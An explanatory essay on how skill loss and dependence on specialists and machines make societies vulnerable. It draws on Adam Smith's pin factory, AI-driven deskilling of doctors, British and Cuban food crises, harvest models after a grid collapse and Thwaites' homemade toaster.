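# Skill loss and dependence on technology as a source of societal vulnerability, compared with dependence on other people

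## Basic ideas of skill, specialisation and dependence

Skill loss is the decline or disappearance of a practical ability that a person, an organisation or a whole society once had. It usually happens because people hand a task to someone who does it better or more cheaply, or to a machine, and stop practising it themselves. Most adults in rich countries cannot grow a year's food, weave cloth or set a broken bone, yet they live longer and more comfortably than ancestors who could do more of these things. This arrangement works only as long as farmers, mills and surgeons keep providing these goods and services. AI systems now write, diagnose and program for many people, which has renewed interest in when such reliance endangers a society and whether relying on a machine differs from relying on another person.

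A practical skill is the ability to do a task to a usable standard. It requires more than knowing that the task is possible or having read how to do it. Much of the difference is tacit knowledge, know-how that people pass on by practice and example and never fully write down. People stop doing tasks themselves either through specialisation, in which they divide the work so that each does a few tasks and relies on others for the rest, or through automation, in which a machine or program takes over the task.

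### Why specialisation pays, and what it costs

The standard account of the gains from specialisation comes from Adam Smith, the Scottish philosopher and economist, who opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin workshop. The first chapter, *Of the Division of Labor* in Econlib's edition, describes ten men who split the work among them. One drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, and so on. There were about eighteen operations, so some men did two or three. Together they made some 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought that someone working alone, without training in the trade, could not have made twenty pins a day, and perhaps not even one.

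Smith gave three reasons for the gain. People who do one thing all day become very quick at it, and they lose no time moving between places and tools. They are also more likely to think of a machine for the job, so specialisation can lead to automation. Smith's example is a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. He tied a string from the valve to another part of the engine, so that the engine worked the valve and he could go and play.

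Smith used nail-making to show how specialisation makes workers faster. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make two or three hundred a day, all of them bad. One who made them now and then could make eight hundred to a thousand a day, and boys under twenty who had never done any other work could make more than 2,300. Smith was told the first figure but had watched the boys himself.

Adam Smith's pin-making figures are less reliable than their fame suggests. In *How Adam Smith Found Inspiration in French Texts on Pin Making*, Peaucelle and Guthrie (2011) traced them to French technical writing and concluded that Smith had no data on pin-makers working alone. They based their own estimate on the guild examination, in which a candidate for master had to make a thousand pins, performing every operation. They guess that this took half a day. At that rate, a trained pin-maker working alone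 would make about 2,000 pins a day, and dividing the work would raise output about 2.4 times, not the 240 times that Smith's numbers imply. They call the estimate approximate because candidates had reason to work slowly and used simpler tools. They also count eight or nine trades in the French workshops, well short of the eighteen in Smith's account. The economist John Kay, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Adam Smith and Pin Making* (2022), thinks that Smith's argument holds despite the faulty illustration, and Peaucelle and Guthrie agree.

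The correction is more useful than the original for understanding dependence, because combining the two sets of figures splits Smith's factor of 240 into two parts. Training accounts for a factor of about 100 (an untrained person makes 20 pins and a trained one 2,000), and dividing the work accounts for the remaining 2.4. The numbers are rough, but training has much the larger effect. If a country went back from workshops to lone pin-makers, the same people would make a bit under half as many pins, whereas if it had no pin-makers left, it would get almost none until somebody learnt the trade again.

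Learning it took a while. Under the guild's rules a pin-maker spent four years as an apprentice and one as a journeyman before the examination, and could then make a pin from start to finish. A worker in a divided shop could get by with far less. Peaucelle and Guthrie quote an eighteenth-century engineer, Perronet, on a man who cut 36,000 pin shanks an hour. No single workshop could keep the cutter busy, so he went round several, and the scissors had raised a callus an inch thick on his right hand. Smith feared elsewhere that such narrow work dulls the mind, but it has a plainer cost too: a man who only cuts shanks needs several other people before there is a pin. (Many French pin-workers did in fact move between tasks, so the cutter is an extreme case.)

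Everyone else is in the same position as the cutter for nearly everything they use. Smith traced a labourer's coarse woollen coat to the shepherd, the spinner and the weaver, and also to the sailors who fetched the dyes and the miners who dug the ore for the shears. He concluded that even the poorest person in a rich country depends on the work of many thousands of people.

In an essay for Econlib, the political scientist Michael Munger traces pin-making from the lone artisan, through workshops that divided the labour, to the machine that John Howe, an American doctor, patented in 1832. As machines took over, the trade needed fewer and fewer people. Those who remain have a general knowledge of the whole line and oversee it, mainly stepping in when something breaks. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Of pins and things*, the United Kingdom had two pin factories by 1978, and modern output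 is 800,000 pins a day per worker.

Munger estimates that he could make a hundred or more pins a day with wire, cutters and a file, but he buys them because his time is worth more. This kind of reliance is harmless. *Dependence*, a stronger condition, means needing a supplier, human or machine, that nobody could replace in time if it were lost. Hardly anyone depends on pins in this sense, since people can do without them for months, but a diabetic who needs insulin depends on whoever makes it.

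### Deskilling and never-skilling

Medical educators worried about AI's effect on trainee doctors have supplied some of the subject's vocabulary. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill that a person, organisation or society once had. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during the years of learning. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, credits the physicians Berzin and Topol with introducing these terms together with *mis-skilling*, which means learning a machine's mistakes as if they were knowledge.

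A skill that has badly faded can be hard to tell from one that never formed. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, mention a second-year hospital resident whose AI-written note was flawless but who struggled to explain its reasoning when asked. One conversation cannot show whether the resident had lost the reasoning or never learnt it. Greengrass makes the same point about tests, noting that the two may look the same on a single assessment without AI. Greengrass expects them to differ in how quickly the skill can be relearnt. Research on memory has found that people relearn apparently forgotten material faster than they learn new material, so a doctor who once had the skill should regain it faster than another doctor could learn it for the first time. Nobody has yet tested this for doctors who use AI.

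If the prediction holds, a workforce of lapsed experts would need practice to recover its skills, whereas one that never learnt them would need teachers, who eventually retire. Smith's nail-making example does not test this, because the blacksmith who made two hundred bad nails had never learnt to make them, and Smith gives no figure for a nailer who had learnt and then stopped for ten years.

Seniority protects only partly against never-skilling. Greengrass argues that an experienced doctor who lets AI settle every case of an unfamiliar kind may never learn to recognise that kind, and that doctors are most likely to want help with such cases. This is also a hypothesis. In *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026), a news report on the field, the researcher Laurah Turner sums up the comparative evidence as "sparks of signal".

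### Persons, organisations and societies

A society can keep a skill through a few thousand specialists even when a million other people have forgotten it. This is the normal result of specialisation, so surveys showing that most people can no longer do something are poor evidence of whether the society has lost the skill. Whether the society keeps it depends on how many practitioners are left and whether anyone is learning from them.

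British craft records show how few people may still have a particular skill. The charity Heritage Crafts lists traditional crafts by how likely they are to survive. According to IHBC's *Heritage Crafts Red List of Endangered Crafts 2025 published* (2025), the latest edition covers 285 crafts, of which the charity considers 72 critically endangered and 93 endangered. The Heritage Crafts Association's *The HCA Red List of Endangered Crafts* (2019) added the making of paper moulds and deckles, the frames on which papermakers form sheets by hand, to its extinct category because the last practitioner in Britain, Ron MacDonald, had died in 2017.

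A craft can die out in one country without its products becoming unavailable or the skill being lost for good. Cricket ball making had died out in Britain by 2017, but the balls were still available. The MERL's *Heritage Crafts at Risk* explains that workers in India and Pakistan make the ones marked "Made in England", and British firms only finish them. Sieve and riddle making was on the same list of extinct crafts, but NSEAD's *Craft skills* reports that two new makers then revived it. It presumably helped that sieves are simple and that old ones survive to copy. A skill would be harder to revive if its products showed less of how they were made.

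Organisations, which sit between the individual and society, can have skills that none of their members has alone. Smith's workshop could make pins even if none of its ten men could make one by himself, because part of the skill lay in how they worked together. If the cutter left, the master could hire another. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) argues that this remedy is limited, because recruitment moves experts between firms but cannot produce new ones on demand. A firm that replaces its trainees with AI keeps all the savings, but the resulting shortage of experts affects every firm that later wants to hire one. Each firm may be acting sensibly while the profession as a whole loses expertise. The loss may go unnoticed for years because the existing experts continue to check the AI's work.

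*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes the same mechanism in software, where firms may keep their senior programmers but hire fewer of the juniors who would later become senior. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which novices pick up tacit knowledge by working beside experts. In the model, better automation of entry-level work raises output at once, but it can lower growth and welfare if it moves novices away from the most productive experts, even when entry-level employment is unchanged. These are arguments about where incentives lead, and Lovett states explicitly that the loss of expertise by a whole profession is a prediction that nobody has yet observed.

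### From handing over a task to harm

The worry that skill loss endangers society rests on a chain of events. Someone hands a task over to a supplier, stops practising it, and gradually loses the skill. The supplier then fails, nobody can step in, and people come to harm. Evidence that one step happens does not show that the next will follow, and much confusion in the debate comes from assuming that it does.

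Suppose a village smith relies on a specialist for nails. He might still make a batch now and then and so stay in practice. If he does stop, he may retain more of the skill than he expects. If the specialist falls ill, the smith's lack of practice did not cause the illness. Even then, the next village may have a nailer, or the smith may be able to make a few hundred rough nails that still hold a roof down. If there are no nails for a month, most of the building can wait.

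If each of the five steps after the handover followed from those before it four times in five, harm would result in about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If each followed half the time, harm would result in about 3 per cent of cases. Cases where every step is likely still warrant concern, but a well-made study of fading skill leaves most of the steps towards harm unproven.

For AI, even the early links rest on limited evidence. Lovett regards it as established that people can perform well with AI and poorly without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) is more cautious about skills fading at work. The evidence it finds for fading is one contested observational study in medicine, a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings, which it weighs against a large body of contrary results from earlier technologies. People who do worse without a tool than with it may still be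 as good without it as they were before it arrived. To show fading, researchers therefore have to compare people's unaided work before and after they had the tool, or compare them with similar people who never had it. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, diagram the possible routes from one failure to another, but concede that the strength and direction of the links remain largely untested.

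In a less noticeable variant of the chain, the supplier keeps running but gets things wrong. Lovett points out that checking an AI's work takes the expertise that AI use may wear away. When a machine stops, it is obvious that people need a fallback (a person, stock, tool or procedure kept ready for the purpose), but people who can no longer judge its output get no such warning when it is wrong.

### Four questions for comparing cases

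Pins, food, flight and software differ too much for a single measure of danger to suit them all. Four questions cover most of what determines whether losing a skill is dangerous.

1. *Who else still has the skill?* English cricketers could turn to India and Pakistan. The answer has to count people who could actually be on hand, and a retired expert in another country may not be.

2. *Can the supplier fail for everyone at once?* In 1794 the Norman district of Bourth had 500 pin-makers in 70 workshops, by the inventory that Peaucelle and Guthrie cite. A fire in one would have left 69. Two automated factories are a different proposition, and so are a thousand separate firms that all run on one program. Engineers speak of correlated failure when many suppliers or users go down together from a shared cause. It does double damage in the chain, since it removes the supplier and the neighbours who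 might have stepped in.

3. *How long does relearning or replacement take, against how long people can wait?* Only the comparison matters. Five years to train a pin-maker is no emergency, because nobody dies for want of a pin, whereas a replacement that takes a month comes too late for people whose food runs out in a week. Stocks help by lengthening the wait that people can bear, and old hands who need only a refresher shorten the other side.

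4. *Does the supplier need the people it serves, or answer to them?* A pin-maker who sells no pins goes hungry, and Smith's butcher and baker provide dinner for much the same reason. Where that need is weak, a contract, a regulator or an election may still give people a hold over the supplier. If they have neither kind of hold, the supplier can withdraw or change its terms at little cost to itself, however reliable its service has been.

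## Food supply in Britain and Cuba

Food is the most familiar case of dependence on other people, because everyone needs it and hardly anyone in rich countries produces it. According to the US Department of Agriculture, about 41 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and 1.9 per cent did in 2000. The International Labour Organization estimates that the worldwide share has fallen from more than two-fifths in 1991 to about a quarter now.

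Workers in Britain moved out of farming earlier than in most countries. In *Agriculture*, the official history of British farming in the Second World War, Murray (1955) counts 2.8 million people working in agriculture in 1871 and 2.2 million in 1911, while the population grew from about 33 million to 45 million. The food industry as a whole now supports 4.1 million jobs in Great Britain, or 11.7 per cent of the workforce, according to *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026), a review by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. Most of these people process, move, sell or serve food that others have grown.

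### If the shops closed

If the shops closed, a city household would first eat the food it had at home. In a 2025 British government survey cited by the National Audit Office, 66 per cent of respondents had food that needed no cooking and would last about three days. Households with gas or electricity could then cook their rice, pasta and flour. They could also cut portions and pool supplies with neighbours.

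In a food crisis, some practical skills would help immediately, such as cooking without mains power or feeding a street from one kitchen. Lang, Neumann and So (2025), in *Just in Case*, a study of how the British public would cope with such a crisis, suggest calling on festival caterers, who do this kind of cooking for a living. They also list the public's poor understanding of how to handle food without the usual technology as a threat in its own right. But they think it impossible for everyone to take up farming, and they warn that what a household grows may be little more than symbolic.

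Suppose, for example, that the shops close on 1 October and a household has two weeks' food and one member who grew up on a farm. The first new crop to yield much food energy would be early potatoes, planted in late March and harvested in late June, about 270 days after the closure. The household would therefore have no food for about 256 days (270 − 14). Halving portions would make the food last 28 days and reduce the gap to 242 days. Even if the shops closed on planting day, the harvest would be around 100 days away and the gap would be 86 days. The member's farming experience would affect the size of the harvest, but could bring it forward by a week or two at most.

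Only a stock can fill a gap of that kind. At 2,000 kilocalories a day, one person needs 540,000 for the 270 days, which is about 155 kilograms of flour or rice. Few flats have room for that much per head, but a state can store it. Finland's government keeps grain reserves equal to about nine months' consumption, the National Audit Office notes, which happens to match the wait in the example. (The reserve covers the grain that Finns normally eat, so it would run out sooner if they had to live on grain alone.)

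Land is the other limit. A traditional British allotment, a rented vegetable plot, covers about 250 square metres. If the household planted all of it with potatoes and got three kilograms from each square metre, it would harvest 750 kilograms, enough to give one adult 2,000 kilocalories a day for about nine months. A family of four would need five such plots to feed itself for a year. Each plot would also need about 60 kilograms of seed potatoes, which the family would have to store uneaten over the winter.

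Like the household with its potatoes, a country that loses its food supply needs stocks that last until a replacement is ready. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a deliberately unrealistic case in which the United States loses all its farming and foreign trade at once, but its factories and power lines remain intact. Large food reserves then give industry time to scale up production of foods that need no farm crops.

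### Britain in two world wars

Britain's dependence on foreign food began with a change in what its farmers grew. By Murray's figures, the farmed area of the United Kingdom shrank by only half a million acres out of 47.3 million between 1875 and 1914, but cropland fell by 4.4 million acres and grassland grew by almost as much. Cheap grain was arriving from the prairies, and farmers earned more from meat and milk. An acre of crops that people eat directly provides three or four times as much food energy as an acre of grass does through livestock, so the country produced less food energy. British farms could feed some 26 million people in the early 1870s and fewer than 16 million by 1914, about a third of the population.

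Governments knowingly accepted this. A Royal Commission reported in 1903 that even a war at sea would not seriously reduce food imports unless there was a naval disaster, which it did not expect. The state made no serious effort to grow more food until the end of 1916, when German submarines were already sinking the ships that carried imports. Martin, a historian, reports in *Learning from the past to face the challenges of food security*, a paper for policymakers, that the campaign added 1.5 million acres of arable land. In 1918 home supplies would have fed the country for about 155 days of the year, up from 125 before the war. Prices then collapsed, Parliament repealed the guarantees it had given farmers, and much of the land went back to grass.

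By 1938 Britain imported 70 per cent of its food by cash value, compared with 35 per cent in Switzerland, the next most dependent European country. Britain's imports of food, fodder and fertilizer filled 23 million tons of shipping space a year. This time the government planned ahead. It paid and directed farmers to plough up pasture, and county committees could evict tenants who farmed badly.

The increases were large, but accounts differ on their size. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Sectoral shifts in supply, wartime agriculture edition* (2026), the land under the plough grew by 47 per cent, from 11.8 million acres in 1939 to 17.3 million in 1943. The harvest of wheat, barley and oats rose from 4.2 to 7.6 million tons. Martin gives a 66 per cent rise in cultivated land, which does not match the acreages in the same paper (under 12 million to over 16 million in England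 and Wales). Citing the official history, Martin reports that by 1944 farmers were growing 90 per cent more wheat than before the war, 87 per cent more potatoes and 45 per cent more vegetables.

War broke out in September 1939, after that year's grain had been harvested, so the first crops sown in wartime did not ripen until the following summer. Harvests peaked in 1943 and 1944. Ploughing added almost nothing to the food supply in the first year and met only part of the need in the next three, while imports covered the rest. Nearly 90 per cent of the wheat in British bread had come from abroad before the war, mostly from North America and Australia, and the Ministry of Food treated American wheat as crucial throughout the war. Murray calls the import programme the key to every change in the cropping plan.

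Changing what people ate worked much faster than changing what farmers grew. The Ministry rationed meat, sugar and butter. In April 1942 it also told millers to turn 85 per cent of the grain into flour, up from 73 to 76 per cent, when most of the bran had been left for animals. This produced 12 to 16 per cent more flour from the same cargo without waiting for a harvest. People ate the resulting greyish "National Loaf", although they disliked it.

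The "Dig for Victory" campaign is the best-remembered part of the effort, but it probably contributed the least food energy. It raised the number of allotments from around 815,000 to over 1.4 million, according to *Feeding the Nation*, a museum's account of the period. If all those plots had grown only potatoes, at the yield assumed above, they would have fed about 1.1 million people for a year, out of a population of some 47 million. The allotments were valuable mainly because they supplied fresh vegetables without taking up shipping space.

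Britain still had the skill to farm in 1939. It had hundreds of thousands of working farmers, millions of acres of grassland that had once been ploughed, and a farming press and advisers to spread techniques. Many recruits to the Women's Land Army came from towns and had never worked on a farm, but they joined people who could show them what to do. Farmers also had more machinery and fertilizer at the end of the war than at the start. Britain had let its number of farmers and its area of ploughed land fall to levels that made sense in peacetime, and it could increase both again because imports kept arriving in the meantime.

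### Britain in 2025 and 2026

On the usual measure, Britain now produces a far larger share of its own food than it did in 1938. Officials divide the value of raw food that British farms produce by the value of raw food that people in Britain consume. The ratio was about 60 per cent in 2025, down from 65 per cent in 2024 and roughly 78 per cent in the 1980s. Farmers Weekly's *UK food self-sufficiency falls as import costs rise* attributes the fall from 2024 mainly to dearer imports and cheaper exports, since farm output hardly changed.

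The monetary value of food is a poor guide to survival, because a pound buys far more food energy as wheat than as strawberries. The UK is more self-sufficient in wheat than in food overall. FarmingUK's *Climate impacts blamed as UK food self-sufficiency drops to 60%* puts wheat self-sufficiency by volume at 83 per cent in 2025 and 79 per cent in 2024. Both figures are well below the average of the previous ten years, and the 2025 drought contributed to England's second-worst harvest on record.

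British farms and food factories depend on foreign suppliers for much of their fertilizer, animal feed, packaging and energy. War between the United States, Israel and Iran, which began in February 2026, raised fertilizer prices for British farmers and energy costs for everyone who handles food after it leaves the farm. Even a highly skilled farmer may be able to do little about fertilizer prices. The government cut some food tariffs. It also helped a bioethanol plant to restart because the plant produces carbon dioxide as a by-product. Abattoirs and drinks makers need the gas, and shortages in 2018 and 2022 had forced some manufacturers to stop or change production.

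Britain's food supply has held up well so far. The *United Kingdom Food Security Digest 2025* (2025), the latest official review by Defra, the environment and food ministry, reports that during the year a storm closed the port of Holyhead for five weeks. The port normally handles between 5 and 10 per cent of the country's meat and dairy imports. Cyber-attacks on two food retailers, Marks and Spencer and the Co-op, also left some of their shelves empty, but the country did not run short. The National Audit Office credits businesses' commercial interest in keeping food moving and their ability to switch quickly to other suppliers, routes and shops. The ministry's fuller survey, the *United Kingdom Food Security Report 2024* (2024), likewise treats diverse sources without single points of failure as the core of a secure supply.

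Each of those shocks left most of the system working, so there were alternatives to switch to. A national power cut would be a correlated failure, in which many parts of the system fail at once. About half of the food eaten in Britain passes through refrigerated warehouses and lorries. Tills and ordering systems would also stop working. Shops hold little or no stock behind the shelves, because goods arrive just in time for sale and storage costs money. Ministry officials expect such a cut to disrupt food distribution quickly and widely, and possibly to cause shortages.

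Preparations for that case are limited. A 2023 national exercise that simulated a countrywide blackout led to a recommendation for detailed emergency plans in each key sector. In 2024 the ministry decided that a full emergency food plan would cost too much for such an unlikely event, and it is drawing up a more basic one. It expanded its food supply resilience team from 6.5 to 16.5 full-time posts in May 2026. Most local emergency planning bodies have no specific scenario for a food shortage. Food companies would have to carry out the ministry's general response plan but have not seen it.

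Other countries have gone further. Besides Finland's grain reserves, the auditors describe a Swedish pilot of state-owned mobile generators for critical parts of the food chain. Sweden has also begun to build grain reserves and is considering mobile mills, because hardly any households can grind wheat into flour. The auditors did not check how well any of these schemes work.

Lang and colleagues argue that Britain is relying on the memory of its wartime success, although the conditions that made it possible have gone. The country no longer has an empire to feed it or a navy able to protect long supply routes, and its people have grown up with shops that are always open. Lang and colleagues want local authorities to map what each community could contribute in a crisis, from storage to cooks, and the state to restore some of the slack that just-in-time supply has removed. They object to leaving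 preparation to households, because advice to store three days' food is of little use to people who cannot afford next week's. They argue persuasively that Britain lacks a fallback, but their case is weaker on how likely the worst outcomes are, since nobody has tested the modern system to the point of failure.

### Cuba's Special Period

Cuba's suppliers did fail, nearly all at once. By the 1980s the island had some of the most industrialised farming in Latin America. Large state farms grew sugar with tractors and imported chemicals. The Soviet Union and its allies bought the sugar at well above the world price and sent Cuba oil, fertilizer, machinery, animal feed and much of its food in return. This trade collapsed between 1989 and 1993, and Cuba's total imports fell by about three-quarters while the United States kept up its embargo. The government called the emergency the "Special Period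 in Time of Peace".

The epidemiologist Manuel Franco and colleagues estimate that average food energy in Cuba fell from about 2,900 kilocalories a day in the late 1980s to under 1,900 in 1993. Other series show a smaller drop. Adults lost several kilograms on average, partly because they were walking and cycling instead of taking buses. More than 50,000 people developed a nerve disease that damaged sight or sensation, which doctors linked to poor diet. Because rationing spread the shortage widely, Cubans went hungry but there was no mass famine.

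Cuban farmers went back to using animals, and the number of working oxen more than doubled during the 1990s, to several hundred thousand. Cuba could do this because the older methods had never quite died out. Small private farmers held perhaps a fifth of the farmland, and many had kept oxen on plots where a tractor was not worth having. They knew how to break in an animal, make a yoke and plough a straight furrow, and they taught people from the state farms. The move to biological pest control also built on work Cuban scientists had been doing before the crisis.

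Even with teachers available, the change was slow. An ox needs two or three years before it can do heavy work, so the number of trained animals limited progress in the first seasons. The state farms were poorly suited to ox teams, and in 1993 the government began turning most of them into cooperatives. Meanwhile, people in towns planted vacant lots and built raised beds of compost, called *organopónicos*. Within a decade these supplied a large share of the fresh vegetables in Havana and other cities.

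How far this succeeded is still disputed. Supporters, including the agroecologist Miguel Altieri, say Cuba learned to produce much of its food without the chemicals and fuel it had lost. They point out that peasant farms using few bought inputs produced far more than their share of the land would suggest. Critics answer that Cuba kept importing most of its staple foods. They attribute much of the recovery to the legalisation of farmers' markets in 1994, money from tourists and relatives abroad and, from 2000, cheap Venezuelan oil.

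The two sides are partly counting different foods. Production of vegetables, roots and plantains recovered well, and Cuba grows most of what it eats of them. It cannot easily grow wheat, and it has kept importing much of its rice, cooking oil and chicken. Lettuce from a city garden adds vitamins to a meal but little energy. Surviving skill therefore made the crisis milder and helped the diet recover, but there is no sign that it ever ended Cuba's dependence on foreign suppliers. Because so many things changed together, nobody can say with confidence how much of the recovery came from farming with oxen and how much from access to dollars.

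### Cuba in 2026

Three decades later, Cuba is short of food again. It imports about 80 per cent of what it eats, according to *Por qué Cuba no produce suficiente comida y depende del exterior* (2026), a BBC article republished by Prensa Libre. The article lists the causes as long reliance on sugar, failed state planning, decades of erratic decisions and United States sanctions. Cubans and outsiders disagree bitterly about how much each one matters. The article does not list a shortage of people who know how to farm as a cause.

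Much of Cuba's present food problem lies in distribution. *Widespread Hunger in Cuba* (Gomez, 2026) cites the Cuban journalist Daniella Fernández, who found that an ear of corn left the farm at 30 pesos and sold for 200 to 250 in Havana's street markets. The farmer received 12 to 15 per cent of the final price, and fuel and transport costs accounted for the increase. *Cuba's Food System Faces Collapse* (Hernandez, 2026) reports an analysis by the monitoring group Food Monitor Program, which found horse-drawn carts and modified bicycles doing the work of the formal delivery network. People have again revived an old technique, but carts move small loads slowly, and Havana needs a lot of food every day.

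Cubans who cannot pay for food rely on charity. *El hambre en Cuba alcanza niveles preocupantes* (Pradas, 2026) describes a 71-year-old woman who eats lunch three days a week at a church kitchen in the old city, one of many such kitchens. *Para una Cuba con hambre, el PMA aprueba un plan* (Diario de Cuba, 2026) reports that in June the World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency, approved a plan for Cuba worth 116 million dollars up to 2030. That is less than three dollars a year for each of Cuba's roughly ten million people.

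The government no longer plays the problem down. *Cuban Food Crisis Declared National Security Issue by Díaz-Canel* (Navarro, 2026) reports that President Miguel Díaz-Canel told the Communist Party's leadership in June that there is "no sovereignty with an empty plate". *Cuban Government Forced to Overhaul Agricultural Policies Amid Food Crisis* (Pena, 2026) reports that the reforms announced that week give individuals and firms wider rights to use state land, and cooperatives more freedom over prices and sales. Most of this news comes from outlets hostile to the government, though it is hard to attribute the price of corn or the party's own announcements to that hostility. The reforms treat the shortage as a matter of incentives and permissions, which may well be correct, but they will not supply diesel.

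### Harvests without industrial inputs

Cuba lost its farm inputs while the rest of the world kept theirs. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2024) estimates what would happen to harvests if nearly everyone lost them at the same time. In its scenario, a solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a pandemic or cyber-attacks damage electrical grids across the world. Without power, factories stop making fertilizer and pesticides, refineries stop making fuel, and electric irrigation pumps stop running.

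Nobody can run that experiment, so the researchers used existing differences between farming regions. They studied maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which provide most of the protein and energy that people eat. For each crop, they fitted a generalized linear model, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. The model related yield per hectare to factors that included fertilizer, pesticides, machinery, irrigation and natural conditions. They then set the industrial inputs to the levels that would remain after the disaster and used the model to predict yields.

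They divided the aftermath into two phases. In the first year, farmers still have some fuel and chemicals, which they ration, and yields fall by 15 to 37 per cent, depending on the crop. Once the stocks are gone, the losses reach 35 to 48 per cent. Yields fall most in regions with heavily industrial farming, by up to 75 per cent in parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia. Most African countries lose much less because their farmers use few of these inputs now.

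A loss of that size would be a catastrophe, although more than half of the average harvest would survive. The estimate looks optimistic for two reasons. First, it concerns yield per hectare, and without tractors farmers might not manage to plant or harvest every hectare. Second, the model's data on farming without machines come from places where people have done it all their lives. Wheat growers in Kansas or East Anglia have not, and most neither own a draught animal nor have ever worked with one. Their harvests could fall below the prediction until they learned, and they would have fewer experienced people to learn from than the Cubans did.

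Trade would help Britain less than it did in 1940. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, a related analysis, finds that most countries would lose between 25 and 50 per cent of their food imports after an infrastructure loss of this kind. As a rough calculation, suppose Britain produces 60 per cent of its food and imports the rest. If home output fell by the model's global average of 35 to 48 per cent and imports fell by 25 to 50 per cent, the country would lose between 31 and 49 per cent of its supply. The true figure could be higher, since Europe does worse than average in the model. The estimate is also imprecise because the split between home and imported food is measured by monetary value rather than calories. Rationing, coarser bread and eating grain that now goes to livestock would make up for part of the loss. Britain could not cover the rest for long by outbidding its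 neighbours, because the exporting countries would be short of food themselves.

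## Manufactured goods and the knowledge of how to make them

Farmers cut off from industry would run short of tractor parts, tyres and pumps as well as fuel and fertilizer. Knowing how to farm would not help them make these things. No engineer could make them alone from raw materials, and the same is true of much simpler objects.

### What one person can make

In *I, Pencil* (1958), the American economist Leonard Read wrote as a pencil recounting its family tree and claimed that "not a single person on the face of this earth" knows how to make one. The materials listed by Mises Wiki include cedar, graphite, lacquer, wax, glue, pumice and factice, a rubbery substance used in the eraser. Read counted everyone who helped supply them, down to the factory sweeper and the lighthouse keeper who guided the cargo into port.

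Read used the essay to argue for free markets, in which prices coordinate all these people without anyone in charge. His description doesn't depend on that argument, since a pencil from a Soviet state factory needed much the same range of people. But the number of contributors is a poor measure of dependence, because some are easier to replace than others. A pencil company could replace its sweeper in a day but would have more trouble replacing the only person who knew how hot to fire the leads.

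Half a century later, the British design student Thomas Thwaites tried to make an electric toaster from raw materials. He bought the cheapest toaster he could find, for £3.94, and took it apart. The Independent's *How to make a toaster* reports that he found 404 parts made of at least 36 materials. In his talk *How I built a toaster*, Thwaites put the number of materials at more than a hundred. He settled for using five: steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel.

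Thwaites carried iron ore home from a mine and tried to smelt it by a method he dated to the fifteenth century, using a chimney pot as the furnace and hair-dryers and a leaf blower as bellows. According to Metropolis' *The Cost of Convenience*, the result looked something like iron but shattered when he hammered it. He then found a 2001 patent for smelting ore with microwaves and made usable iron in a kitchen microwave oven. He destroyed three ovens during the project. He also extracted copper from Welsh mine water by electrolysis, melted down Canadian coins for nickel and carved a wooden mould for the plastic case.

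The work took nine months, 2,000 miles of travel and £1,187.54, about 300 times the price of the toaster he was copying. The V&A, a design museum in London, notes that this sum covers only his direct spending. Paying himself for full-time work at the British minimum wage of the time, £5.73 an hour, would have added about £9,000. When he plugged the toaster into the mains, it heated up for about five seconds before the element melted.

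Thwaites had a lot of help from the industrial world he was trying to do without, including trains, microwave ovens and the advice of a professor of mineral processing. But he had never smelted anything, and a trained ironworker would have started far ahead of him. In a passage quoted by Marketplace (2009), he thought he would probably have managed with the old method after a few more tries. He told Machine Design, in *A toast to reverse engineering*, that he had expected smelting to be easy because "we" had done it for thousands of years, but had realised that "we're not innately smarter than our ancestors".

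His experiment therefore combined a lack of training with a lack of colleagues, as did Adam Smith's comparison of an untrained pin-maker with a workshop. It also set a harder target than survival requires, since a person can make toast with a fire and a fork. Some manufactured goods, such as insulin and water-pump motors, have no such crude substitute.

### Where the knowledge is

A company that assembles toasters could not make one from ore and oil. It buys wire from one firm and heating elements from another, and those firms buy metal from refineries. Each firm needs to know only how to do its own part of the work and what to order from its suppliers.

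People hold much of the knowledge needed to make manufactured goods. A press operator, for example, can tell from the sound that a sheet has gone in crooked. Some knowledge belongs to the firm as a whole, such as the order in which its departments check a new part, which nobody may know in full. Some is built into equipment. The steel mould for a toaster's case reflects months of a toolmaker's decisions about shape and shrinkage, and an operator can use it without understanding any of them. Manufacturing also depends on links between firms, including shared screw sizes, the name of a supplier who can deliver by Friday, and enough trust to ship goods before payment arrives.

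A factory's equipment and its workers' skills can be lost separately. After a bankruptcy, the machines may still be in good order when the people who could adjust them have scattered, or the former workers may remember everything but have no equipment to use. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a country's ability to make nuclear weapons as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, and examines how a state could deliberately dismantle it so that disarmament lasts. A civilian industry can lose its ability to make things in much the same way without anyone intending it.

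### Knowledge that dies with its holders

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi have made the best-known case that a modern society can lose a technology. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that weapons design depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If designers stop working and train no successors, much of their skill will be lost, even though the textbook physics will survive. Anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent them to some extent. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this "uninvention" and welcome the prospect because it would make disarmament easier to sustain.

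The historical evidence comes from attempts to copy the first American bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the argument, describes how a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb in 1945. Although Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave them top priority, they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken without a design to copy. Britain, which had sent scientists to work on the original, also took longer than the Americans.

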